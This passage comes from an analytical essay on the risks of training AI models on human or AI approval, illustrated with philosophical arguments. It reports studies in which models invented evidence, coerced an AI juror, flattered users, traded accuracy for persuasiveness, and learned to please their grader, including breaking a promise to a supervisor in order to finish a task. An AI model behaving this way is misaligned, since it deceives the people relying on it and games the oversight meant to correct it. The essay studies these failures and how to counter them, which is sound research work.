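Next, they changed the reward so that a prosecutor lost 0.3 for each illegitimate strategy the checking model found, a third of the most it could gain against the stubborn juror. With the guidance still in place, 200 steps of this training cut illegitimate strategies by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

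The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. With guidance and penalties, the juror's shift grew by 27.3% and 26.0% during training, whereas rewarding belief alone had increased it by about 75% for the 4B model. Adding the clean transcripts raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%, and this combination gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty. Some of the lost persuasiveness had come from claims the prosecutor should never have made, so the loss is smaller than it looks.

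The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion. A likely reason is that a checker can spot coercion from the speech alone, but has to compare the speech with the evidence to find a distortion.

The third approach taught the prosecutors to recognise invented evidence. They learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many illegitimate strategies as before. Models trained with penalties behaved better without becoming much better at recognising invented evidence. If the same holds for philosophy, a model that can explain fallacies may still commit them when they are rewarded.

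The penalty depends on the checker's accuracy. On a sample of 30 trials, PhD students in computer science agreed with the checker's verdicts 95% of the time, but they were reviewing its answers, which may have biased them towards agreement. The prosecutor models were also small by current standards. A 14B model behaved similarly, and the safeguards worked much the same with a different model as the juror, but Wei and colleagues did not train a model close in size to the strongest systems.

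### Do people respond as the simulated juror did?

The juror was an AI model, and people may be harder to fool. But the largest study with human participants suggests that the link between persuasion and inaccuracy also holds outside simulations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

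Training a model further after it had first learned from text made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the person. These methods seemed to work by getting models to produce a lot of relevant information quickly, and where they made models more persuasive, they systematically made them less accurate.

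This doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. They may prefer replies with more facts, and a model that includes more facts may also get more of them wrong. A philosophical draft could similarly win approval by offering many considerations, each slightly weaker than it looks.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a more limited effect. They gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and measured how far their opinions moved. A model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed opinions more than an earlier version of itself. Further training on pairs of arguments, where one had changed people's minds more than the other, made the model almost no more persuasive.

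That second stage more closely resembles training on approval, so the result counts against the idea that any such training makes a model much more persuasive. But the stage was short and gentle, and the researchers chose its settings to keep the output coherent, without testing which settings persuaded people best. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had the prosecutor produce new speeches throughout training and rewarded the ones that worked.

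*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used that kind of training on contested opinions, which are closer to philosophy than a theft is. Cheng and You took claims from debate websites and earlier persuasion studies, and rewarded a 3B model for moving an AI listener towards a given claim, whether or not the claim was true. The model became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against.

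Cheng and You's experiment shows that RL can raise approval on questions without agreed answers. They did not measure whether the arguments became less sound, and it is hard to see how they could have. The Old Bailey experiment shows that honesty can decline during such training, but the researchers could detect this only because they had a list of the evidence.

### Flattery and misplaced trust

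An argument can also win approval by agreeing with its reader. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training can produce it unintentionally, because people tend to rate agreement highly and the model is rewarded accordingly. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after complaints that it was too sycophantic.

Chandna and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers train on feedback from users than on ratings from paid annotators. This seems right, since a user has her own opinions at stake. A philosopher who grades arguments about a question she has already written on is more like a user than an annotator.

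Sycophancy can also distort the discussion after a draft. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, showed eight models an answer that conflicted with their own. The models were more likely to accept it when it came as a user's objection than when they compared the two answers side by side. They were also more likely to accept an objection that included reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. A casual remark swayed them more than a formal critique, even when the remark offered little justification.

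The experiment tested finished models, so it does not show which part of their training was responsible. It does suggest that if the philosopher tells a model she doubts its argument and it backs down, she has learned little about the argument. She would do better to give it the argument and her objection together, without saying which is hers.

People are not good at noticing when an assistant is unreliable, either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, some always for the wrong one, and some for the right answer half the time.

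When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one only 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, but this difference was not reliable. People trusted the assistants highly at first and lowered their trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion.

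The questions were deliberately hard, and the researchers had told the assistants which side to argue, so the experiment doesn't show how often trained models mislead people. The result is still troubling for philosophy, where people never learn the correct answer. A philosopher might catch a model misquoting a source, but an accurate quotation is weak evidence that the argument built on it is sound.

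### Learning what the grader wants

The prosecutors learned strategies that happened to work on their juror. A model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is seeking the grader's approval or pursuing what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their grader's wishes or their developer's. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one RL run, without safety training, and trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. The first set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second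 set swapped these preferences.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. Late in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. Early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the later model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded than the earlier model's did.

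The researchers ran similar tests on coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The influence of the grader's preference grew during training. When they tested users' preferences against leadership's, with no grader involved, the balance between the two changed much less. The evidence that the grader's influence grew was mixed on two of the four main task sets, and the researchers don't know why.

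They had first tested the method on models trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They also found that training a model to cheat on coding tests made it more sensitive to the grader. For one open model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, though for another it rose only from 2 to 15.

These results come from coding tasks and a few honesty tests on models that had not gone through safety training, so they don't show how often a released chatbot writes philosophy to suit its graders. If one did, the problem would be hard to train away. If a developer noticed that a model's arguments flattered utilitarian readers and recruited more Kantian graders, the model might become more balanced, or it might only learn to flatter the new mix of graders.

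### What carries over to philosophy

None of these tasks is philosophy, and an invented surveillance video would do little for a draft about pig experiments. But a loaded premise or a shifted definition can win approval for a philosophical argument, as invented evidence did in the Old Bailey cases.

A draft might define harm as anything that sets back an animal's interests, which seems reasonable, and two pages later state that harming the innocent is always wrong. The second claim is plausible if harm means something like cruelty, but much less so on the draft's definition, since a vet who keeps a sick dog from running also sets back some of its interests. A reader who remembers accepting both claims may feel bound to accept the conclusion. Another draft might describe experiments on pigs from the start as treating them as mere tools, which already assumes that the experiments are wrong.

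If drafts like these win approval, training will make them more common, as it did with invented evidence. A careful reader can catch the shifted definition but has no list of evidence to check the loaded premise against, and philosophers will disagree about whether that premise is loaded or simply true.

Some of the other strategies carry over almost unchanged. The prosecutors misstated the burden of proof and told the juror how sure to be. A draft can likewise include the claim that the experiments are wrong unless their defenders prove otherwise, or that no reasonable reader could still disagree. A checker could penalise the second claim fairly easily. The first is harder to penalise, because who bears the burden of proof is often part of the dispute, and a penalty would favour one side.

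Wei and colleagues' most successful safeguard would therefore help with only part of the problem, and it would need a checker that can judge arguments. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), people and four AI models assessed debates on topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. The human annotators agreed closely with each other on questions such as whether the reasons supported the claim, but much less on who had won. The models often agreed with them at close to chance levels. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would have to test them on philosophical arguments before relying on one to apply the penalty.

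In some ways, the evaluators in these experiments worked under worse conditions than philosophers do. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes per answer, and the Old Bailey juror was told to believe the prosecutor's evidence. A philosopher can take a month, consult her colleagues and go back to the sources. Training a model on her approval should improve its arguments by reducing the faults she reliably catches, such as invalid inferences, just as accuracy rose once the reward model was given the passage.

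The method of Højmark and colleagues may transfer best, because it works even on questions without a right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. A developer could train two copies of a model on documents that describe graders with opposite tastes, one set favouring Kantian conclusions and the other utilitarian ones, and then ask both copies about the pigs. Different verdicts would be a sign that the model was arguing for whatever its graders liked. They would not be conclusive, because if the graders were expert philosophers, a model might reasonably treat their opinions as evidence about the pigs, which it couldn't do with a taste in quotation marks.

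## How much does it help to stop picking the best of many drafts?

The philosopher could ask for one argument about the pigs and keep whatever she gets. That would end the selection for polish, but also for soundness. Whether she gains or loses depends on what sort of mistakes she makes as a reader, and some probability theory helps show by how much.

### Selection that improves the argument

Suppose someone could score each draft's soundness on a scale where the average draft gets 0, and suppose that her approval has two parts:

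approval = soundness + approval error

This example assumes that soundness and approval error are independent and normally distributed (they follow the bell curve), so a draft's polish gives no clue to its soundness. Variance measures how widely values spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. Soundness has a variance of 1 and approval error has a variance of 3, so the drafts differ more in polish than in soundness. Variances of independent quantities add, so approval has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

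The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. So if she reads 16 drafts, her favourite will score about 3.5 units of approval above the average draft. Soundness accounts for a quarter of the variance in approval and, on average, a quarter of this lead. Her favourite is therefore about 0.9 units sounder than the average draft, and the other 2.6 units are approval error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved that the lead divides in proportion to the variances when soundness and approval error are independent and normal.

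An evaluator who picks her favourite of many drafts will think it is four times as far above average as it really is. It is still a better argument than she could expect from a single draft, and it would be sounder than a fresh one about 74% of the time. More drafts would help further, since the best of 100 is about 5 units above average in approval and 1.25 in soundness.

If all her errors are like this, she shouldn't stop selecting. She would give up 0.9 units of soundness just to avoid being too impressed by the winner, and she could avoid that without the loss by discounting her first impression.

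### Selection that makes it worse

The bell curve assigns almost no probability to an argument that fools her completely. Suppose that one draft in a hundred contains a trick that always wins her approval, such as a shift in the meaning of "harm" that she never notices. If she takes a single draft, she has a 1% chance of getting the trick. If she picks the best of 16, her chance rises to 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. With 100 drafts, it is about 63%.

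Suppose also that drafts with the trick are 3 units less sound than average and the other drafts are as before. The table combines the two effects.

| Drafts read | Lead in approval, no trick | Gain in soundness, no trick | Chance that the winner has the trick | Gain in soundness, with the trick around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.51 | 4% | 0.38 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 7% | 0.43 |
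| 16 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 15% | 0.31 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 1.02 | 26% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 63% | −1.44 |

An evaluator benefits from picking her favourite of a few drafts. The benefit peaks at seven drafts, and by 30 she does no better than if she had taken the first. Picking from 100 overoptimizes for her approval, so her favourite is usually a bad argument, although she likes it more than any other she has read.

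The inputs are invented, but the curve would rise and then fall for a wide range of them. The gain from reading more drafts grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts, while the chance of meeting a rare trick grows almost in proportion to that number. If only one draft in 10,000 had the trick, she could read a few hundred before further reading did harm. Nobody knows how common such tricks are in AI-written philosophy. Training on approval probably makes them more common, as it made invented evidence more common in the Old Bailey experiment.

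The trick is an extreme case of heavy-tailed error, where very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. A value four standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 30,000 draws from a normal distribution, but might turn up once in a few hundred from a heavy-tailed one. If approval error is heavy-tailed and soundness is not, an enormous score usually comes from an enormous error. The more drafts she reads, the more likely she is to find such an error, and the soundness of her favourite falls back towards the average.

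The chosen draft is worse than the average draft only if large scoring errors tend to go with bad arguments. This is easy to believe in philosophy, because an argument can win by hiding a flaw that makes it unsound. But an argument that wins because it is beautifully written may still be good.

### Measuring how far selection goes

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves a model's output from what the model would have written without selection. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is based on the ratio of each text's probability after selection to its probability before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the texts that come out after selection, and it is zero if selection changes nothing.

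For best-of-n selection, the calculation is short. Let u be the share of all possible drafts that a given draft beats, so that a draft with u = 0.9 beats nine out of ten. To win, it has to beat n − 1 rivals, which it does with probability u to the power n − 1, and any of the n drafts could be the winner. Selection therefore makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm comes to

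log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.64 for the best of 4 drafts, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 3.62 for the best of 100. Going from 16 drafts to 100 requires about six times as much reading but only about doubles the distance.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their example, a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely. However many samples the evaluator draws, the distance cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, which is its value when the preferred answer always wins. The formula is nearly exact when a model almost never produces the same text twice, as with long philosophical essays. If the philosopher cares only whether the essay ends in "wrong" or "permissible", selection may shift those verdicts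 much less than it shifts the text.

The same calculation also limits how common any kind of draft can become, which she may find more useful than the distance. Since u is never more than 1, best-of-n selection can make any kind of draft at most n times as common as it was. If a flaw appears in one draft in 10,000, it will appear in at most 16 in 10,000 winners when she picks the best of 16. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and over a long run it can turn a rare habit into a constant one.

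Best-of-n also gains a lot of approval for how far it moves a model's output from where it started. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest gain in reward that any method could achieve at a given KL divergence. It compares three methods with that limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence, for n up to 10,000. Two widely used RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, even after the researchers searched for good settings.

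The formula above probably explains this. The ideal method multiplies each draft's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Best-of-n multiplies it by n × u^(n−1), which grows exponentially with the logarithm of the draft's rank, u. Best-of-n would be exactly ideal if a reader's scores were those logarithms, and it is apparently nearly ideal for ordinary reward models.

So a developer who gave up best-of-n selection and used RL to win back the lost approval would probably change the model more than necessary. But a method that wins approval efficiently also wins approval error efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed that the loss from optimizing an imperfect reward grows with the reward's error and with how far the developer lets the model move. Distance is a crude measure for comparing methods because, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, some large changes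 to a model have nothing to do with the reward, while some small, well-aimed ones change its behaviour a great deal.

### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how selection turns from helpful to harmful. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgments. They then used these smaller models to select answers from GPT-3 models or to train those models, and measured how the gold reward changed.

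It rose and then fell, under both best-of-n selection and RL. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α reflects how much the first bit of selection helps, and β how quickly the imitation's mistakes catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has vanished. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still held. Imitations with more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

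They also noticed that normally distributed, independent errors could not explain the fall, since with such errors more selection always helps a little. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

These curves are several years old and come from models far weaker than today's. The larger limitation for philosophy is that the gold reward was itself a kind of approval. The curves show what happens when a reward model imitates its evaluator imperfectly. The researchers say the curves do not capture the gap between people's verdicts and what people really want, including cases where raters choose something that only appears right. That gap is the philosopher's problem, because even a reward model that copied her taste perfectly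 would copy her blind spots too.

Grade-school mathematics problems allow a better test, because the answers are either right or wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let a reward model choose among sampled solutions and found that accuracy first improved and then declined as the number of samples grew. They also proved that the best result any selection method can achieve depends on the reward model's error and on how readily the original model produces good answers. So even if none of the philosopher's drafts relies on tricks, she cannot find the best objection to pig experiments by choosing among them unless one of them contains it.

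In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger reward model, then found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which the larger model's score peaked. The peak score grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in feedback raised it by less than the one before. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

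Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence allowed should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the question. A developer may have millions of ratings of chatbot answers but only a few hundred expert verdicts on arguments in animal ethics, and verdicts about Newcomb's problem are of little use for judging those arguments. Such a developer should select only weakly. Collecting more verdicts would help with random noise but not with a mistake that most philosophers make.

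All these experiments used AI evaluators. The best evidence with people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political conversations. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind, then had it choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this made the conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It made a small model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

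With the strongest commercial models of the time, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. If so, picking the best of twenty drafts from one strong model may bring a philosopher less benefit, and also less harm, than you would expect from the figures for 16 independent drafts.

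The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

### Finding the point at which to stop

A little selection helps and a lot can hurt, so the obvious policy is to stop where quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They compare what happens beyond it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

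"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" proves that, for best-of-n and several similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best number of drafts, which the paper's HedgeTune algorithm finds.

HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of outputs, though only once. For maths problems, developers can get these scores by checking the answers. For other tasks, the researchers suggest using a stronger AI judge or a reward model that takes too much compute to run every time. In philosophy, either would be another evaluator with its own errors.

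The philosopher could score 50 drafts on the day she reads them, discuss them with colleagues, and score them again a month later without looking at her first scores. The second scores are closer to her considered judgment, as long as the model that wrote the drafts has not influenced them. If the drafts she liked best at first keep their scores as well as the rest do, she can select from many drafts. If their scores fall the most, she should select from few.

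This procedure has a weakness that she can't fix by being careful. If one draft in a hundred has the trick, a sample of 50 will miss it 60% of the time, and selection will look safe from the scores. If her colleagues miss the trick as well, even a sample that contains it will not help. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related point that the different ways a measure can fail tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. Good results from a test with few drafts can therefore be weak evidence about what happens with many.

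Huang and colleagues propose a method that does not get worse as the number of drafts grows. It discounts high scores and, past a certain point, stops accepting drafts merely for scoring higher. In their experiments, it kept its accuracy when ordinary best-of-n lost some. But someone has to choose how heavily to discount the scores, and in philosophy that choice has to be based on a guess about how badly the evaluator can be fooled.

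### Gentler ways of choosing

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is pessimistic about making AI agents safer by optimizing them less. The method is meant to work because an agent needs more optimization to discover a way of cheating than to do what people want. But the paper argues that reducing optimization uniformly also makes the agent worse at planning and carrying out its task, and that this loss of performance outweighs the benefit.

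The loss of quality is a serious objection for an agent that has to book flights or write software. It is weaker for someone choosing between essays, since she loses only the difference between a good draft and an average one, and can still improve the average draft herself.

She may not have to give up much. In the example without tricks, the best of 4 drafts gains 0.51 units of soundness, more than half of what the best of 16 gains. Where the trick is possible, the best of 4 is about a quarter as likely as the best of 16 to contain it. Most of the benefit of selection comes from the first few drafts, so stopping after three or four is reasonable even for someone who doesn't know how common tricks are.

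Jessica Taylor proposed another approach, the quantilizer, while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A quantilizer ranks the available options and picks one at random from the top portion, such as the best quarter. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the approach with the example of an AI system whose task is to win money on the stock market. The system might crash the market because its goal leaves out everything else its operators care about.

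With this method, the philosopher reads 16 drafts, sets aside the four she likes best, and picks one of the four at random. Her chance of ending up with the trick falls from 15% to 4%, because if one draft has the trick and makes the top four, it still has only a one-in-four chance of being picked. If no draft can contain the trick, her average gain in soundness is 0.60 units, which is less than the 0.88 from taking her favourite but more than the 0.51 from the best of 4, which carries the same 4% risk. If drafts can contain the trick, her average gain is 0.46, slightly more than best-of-n selection gives at any n.

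*Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Picking at random is probably safe, but searching for the most extreme apple may turn up the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. A quantilizer limits how much selection can raise the frequency of a flaw, but if the model writes most of its drafts with the same loaded premise, a random draw will probably have it too. Khalaf and colleagues studied a softer way of choosing, in which higher-scoring drafts are more likely to be picked but the top one isn't always. In one of their tests, the reward model was wrong only about its top-scoring 5% of answers. In that test, with about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen degree of softness raised true quality by about 10% compared with always taking the top-scoring answer.

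She might also average the scores of several evaluators. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 1 of the 3 units of error variance comes from a bias that all philosophers share and the other 2 come from individual taste. Averaging four philosophers' scores cuts the individual part to 0.5, and the gain in soundness from picking the best of 16 drafts rises from 0.88 to 1.12. Adding more philosophers can't raise the gain above 1.25, though it would approach 1.77 if they shared no bias.

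Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging reward models leads towards the ideal result if the models' errors cancel out on average. They left shared biases, the main worry in philosophy, to future work. If a trick fools only some of the evaluators, ranking each draft by its lowest score can work better than averaging, but neither method removes a trick that fools them all.

Finally, she can publish every draft instead of choosing one. If 12 of the 20 conclude that pig experiments are wrong and eight that they are permissible, her readers see a split that she would have hidden by publishing only her favourite. They also have reason to be less impressed that one of the drafts is convincing. The drafts aren't independent opinions, since one model wrote them all. Few people will read 20 essays on the same question, but she could publish her favourite, say how many drafts she read, and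 put the others in an appendix, which would take almost no extra work.

### The selection that remains

If she does none of this and takes the first draft, she removes only the last round of selection. The model that wrote the draft has usually already been through several others.

Developers train models on approval before releasing them, and some of that training is best-of-n selection in another form. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta further trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on the winners of best-of-n selection. Other researchers have since trained models to imitate the winners directly, so that a single draft resembles the best of many. According to Huang and colleagues, such methods are widely used throughout the training of leading models. A philosopher who asks a chatbot for one argument may therefore get something close to a winner chosen by an evaluator she knows nothing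 about, and only the developer can change this.

She may also select without meaning to, by pressing a chatbot's regenerate button until she gets an answer that satisfies her. Suppose one draft in 100 has the trick and always satisfies her, while only one ordinary draft in ten does. About 9% of the drafts she accepts will then have the trick. If only one ordinary draft in 50 satisfies her, the share rises to about 34%. Higher standards make the problem worse because they rule out more ordinary drafts, including ones with good arguments, but never a draft with the trick.

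Choosing a prompt by its results has a similar effect that lasts longer. She might try several ways of asking, find that the drafts are more impressive when she tells the model to argue boldly and cite many considerations, and keep that wording for everything she asks afterwards. Even if she then generates only one draft each time, she has already selected the kind of draft it will be. In the political study, Hackenburg and colleagues had their reward model choose only among replies to the same prompt, and they expect that choosing across prompts would have made the selection more effective. Their most persuasive prompt told the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence. With a later version of GPT-4o, this lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, a much larger drop than best-of-12 selection caused in open-source models.

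She can reduce these effects by settling on a prompt before she sees any output and deciding in advance how many drafts to read. She has much less control over what happens after that. Suppose 100 philosophers each ask a model for one argument about the pigs and read it honestly, and only the one who is most convinced posts hers online. Although none of them picked from a set of drafts, readers see the most convincing of 100 arguments. If the same trick works on all of the philosophers, there is again a 63% chance that the posted argument contains it.

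## Can a model be rewarded for calibrated uncertainty when no answer ever arrives?

Reading fewer drafts doesn't change how sure each draft sounds. The philosopher's one essay may still present it as certain that pig experiments are wrong when its reasons support only "perhaps". Calibrated probabilities would help her. If about 90% of the claims a model rated 90% likely turned out true, and about 40% of those it rated 40% likely, she could treat the second group with caution before finding any flaw in them herself. Developers know how to train a model to do this when the answers eventually arrive. In philosophy the answers don't arrive, so developers have to base the reward on something else, and the model learns to predict that instead.

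### How a scoring rule rewards an honest probability

Meteorologists have long graded rain forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely and says so will pay 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, or 0.21 on average. If she says 100%, she pays 0.30 on average, and if she says 50%, she pays 0.25. In general, when she believes the probability is p and reports q, she expects to pay

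p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if people do best by stating their real probability.

Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same forecaster's average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two published methods for training models to express confidence use rewards that aren't proper, one of them based on a plain difference.

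A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones, because a calibrated forecaster's expected penalty, p × (1 − p), shrinks as her probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

In ordinary RL on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knew. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. They proved that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from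 several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary RL, its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the Brier penalty, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was nearly the same.

### When acceptance settles the score

The Brier score works for weather and elections because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. Suppose instead that a model puts forward a philosophical thesis with a probability, and an evaluator's verdict counts as the outcome. The thesis is 40% likely to be true. The evaluator accepts true theses 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, because the model writes well. The chance of acceptance is

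0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

The model's best report is therefore 72%, which carries an average penalty of about 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the honest 40%. The scoring rule is still proper, but it elicits the probability of the event used for scoring, which here is acceptance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) contains a general proof that training with a strictly proper rule pushes stated confidence towards the average value of the reward signal. In that paper the signal is correctness, but the proof would also apply to approval.

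The developer would see nothing wrong if she plotted the model's probabilities against the evaluator's verdicts, because theses marked 72% would be accepted 72% of the time. But only half of the accepted theses would be true. If the model became more persuasive and the evaluator accepted 80% of false theses, the highest-scoring probability would rise to 84%, although the theses would be no more likely to be true.

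She could correct the figure if she knew the evaluator's error rates. The chance of acceptance is 60% plus 0.3 times the chance that the thesis is true, so a report of 72% implies a 40% chance of truth. But to measure those rates, she would need a set of theses already known to be true or false. If she guessed instead, and wrongly assumed that the evaluator accepted only half of false theses, she would turn the same 72% into a 55% chance of truth.

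Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't make it rain, a model can write an essay that makes acceptance more likely. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that accurately states its chance of success, a, earns a² on average. If the reward were based on acceptance instead of correctness, the model would earn 0.52 at a 72% chance of acceptance and 0.71 at 84%. It would therefore gain by arguing more persuasively, whether or not its arguments were sound.

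### Training on questions that do resolve

A developer could avoid the evaluator by training the model only on questions with answers and hoping that it stays calibrated on philosophy. Carlsmith lists the calibration and humility of good forecasters among the skills that philosophy draws on, so training in forecasting may help. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions about events, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer with a probability. The model also became better calibrated on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning unrelated to the news.

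Damani and colleagues found that calibration also improved outside the training task, but by much less. On six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science, their model's confidence was off by 21 points on average, compared with 46 after ordinary RL and 40 before any RL. Since the error rose from 3 points on the training task to 21 on these questions, it could be much larger on ethics.

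In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had already tested and asked models how likely each was, given the results of related experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked the supported hypotheses above the others, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. Training with proper scoring rules fixed much of this. The researchers then trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The calibration carried over, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

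A philosopher might settle for a model that can't tell good theses from bad ones but gives both modest probabilities, though even those probabilities may be too high. Igoe and colleagues built every area so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, so a model that had learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would look calibrated in the new area too. Nobody knows what share of the theses in philosophy journals are true. If it is 10%, a model that gives them all about 50% is badly overconfident.

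Other studies also suggest that calibration transfers less well to more distant tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a method trained on mathematics improved calibration on science questions and trivia, but that larger shifts remained difficult. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that signals of uncertainty transferred best between tasks that call for similar thinking. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable improvement when signals read from inside the model were transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Philosophy resembles logic in some respects, but a model can follow an argument correctly and still be far too confident in its premises.

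A model may also learn the wrong lesson from questions whose answers become known. In fields with regular feedback, the majority expert view is usually right, so a model does well by setting its probabilities close to expert opinion. On Newcomb's problem, only slightly more philosophers favour taking both boxes than taking one. The model might reasonably count that as weak evidence for taking both, but its training would not have taught it how weak.

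A forecasting question also looks different from a philosophical one, since it usually comes with a date and a source that will settle it. A model could learn to be careful with such questions and confident everywhere else, especially if its developer also trains it on readers' approval of essays. Calibration tests would not reveal this, because their questions have answers too.

### Scoring answers against other people's answers

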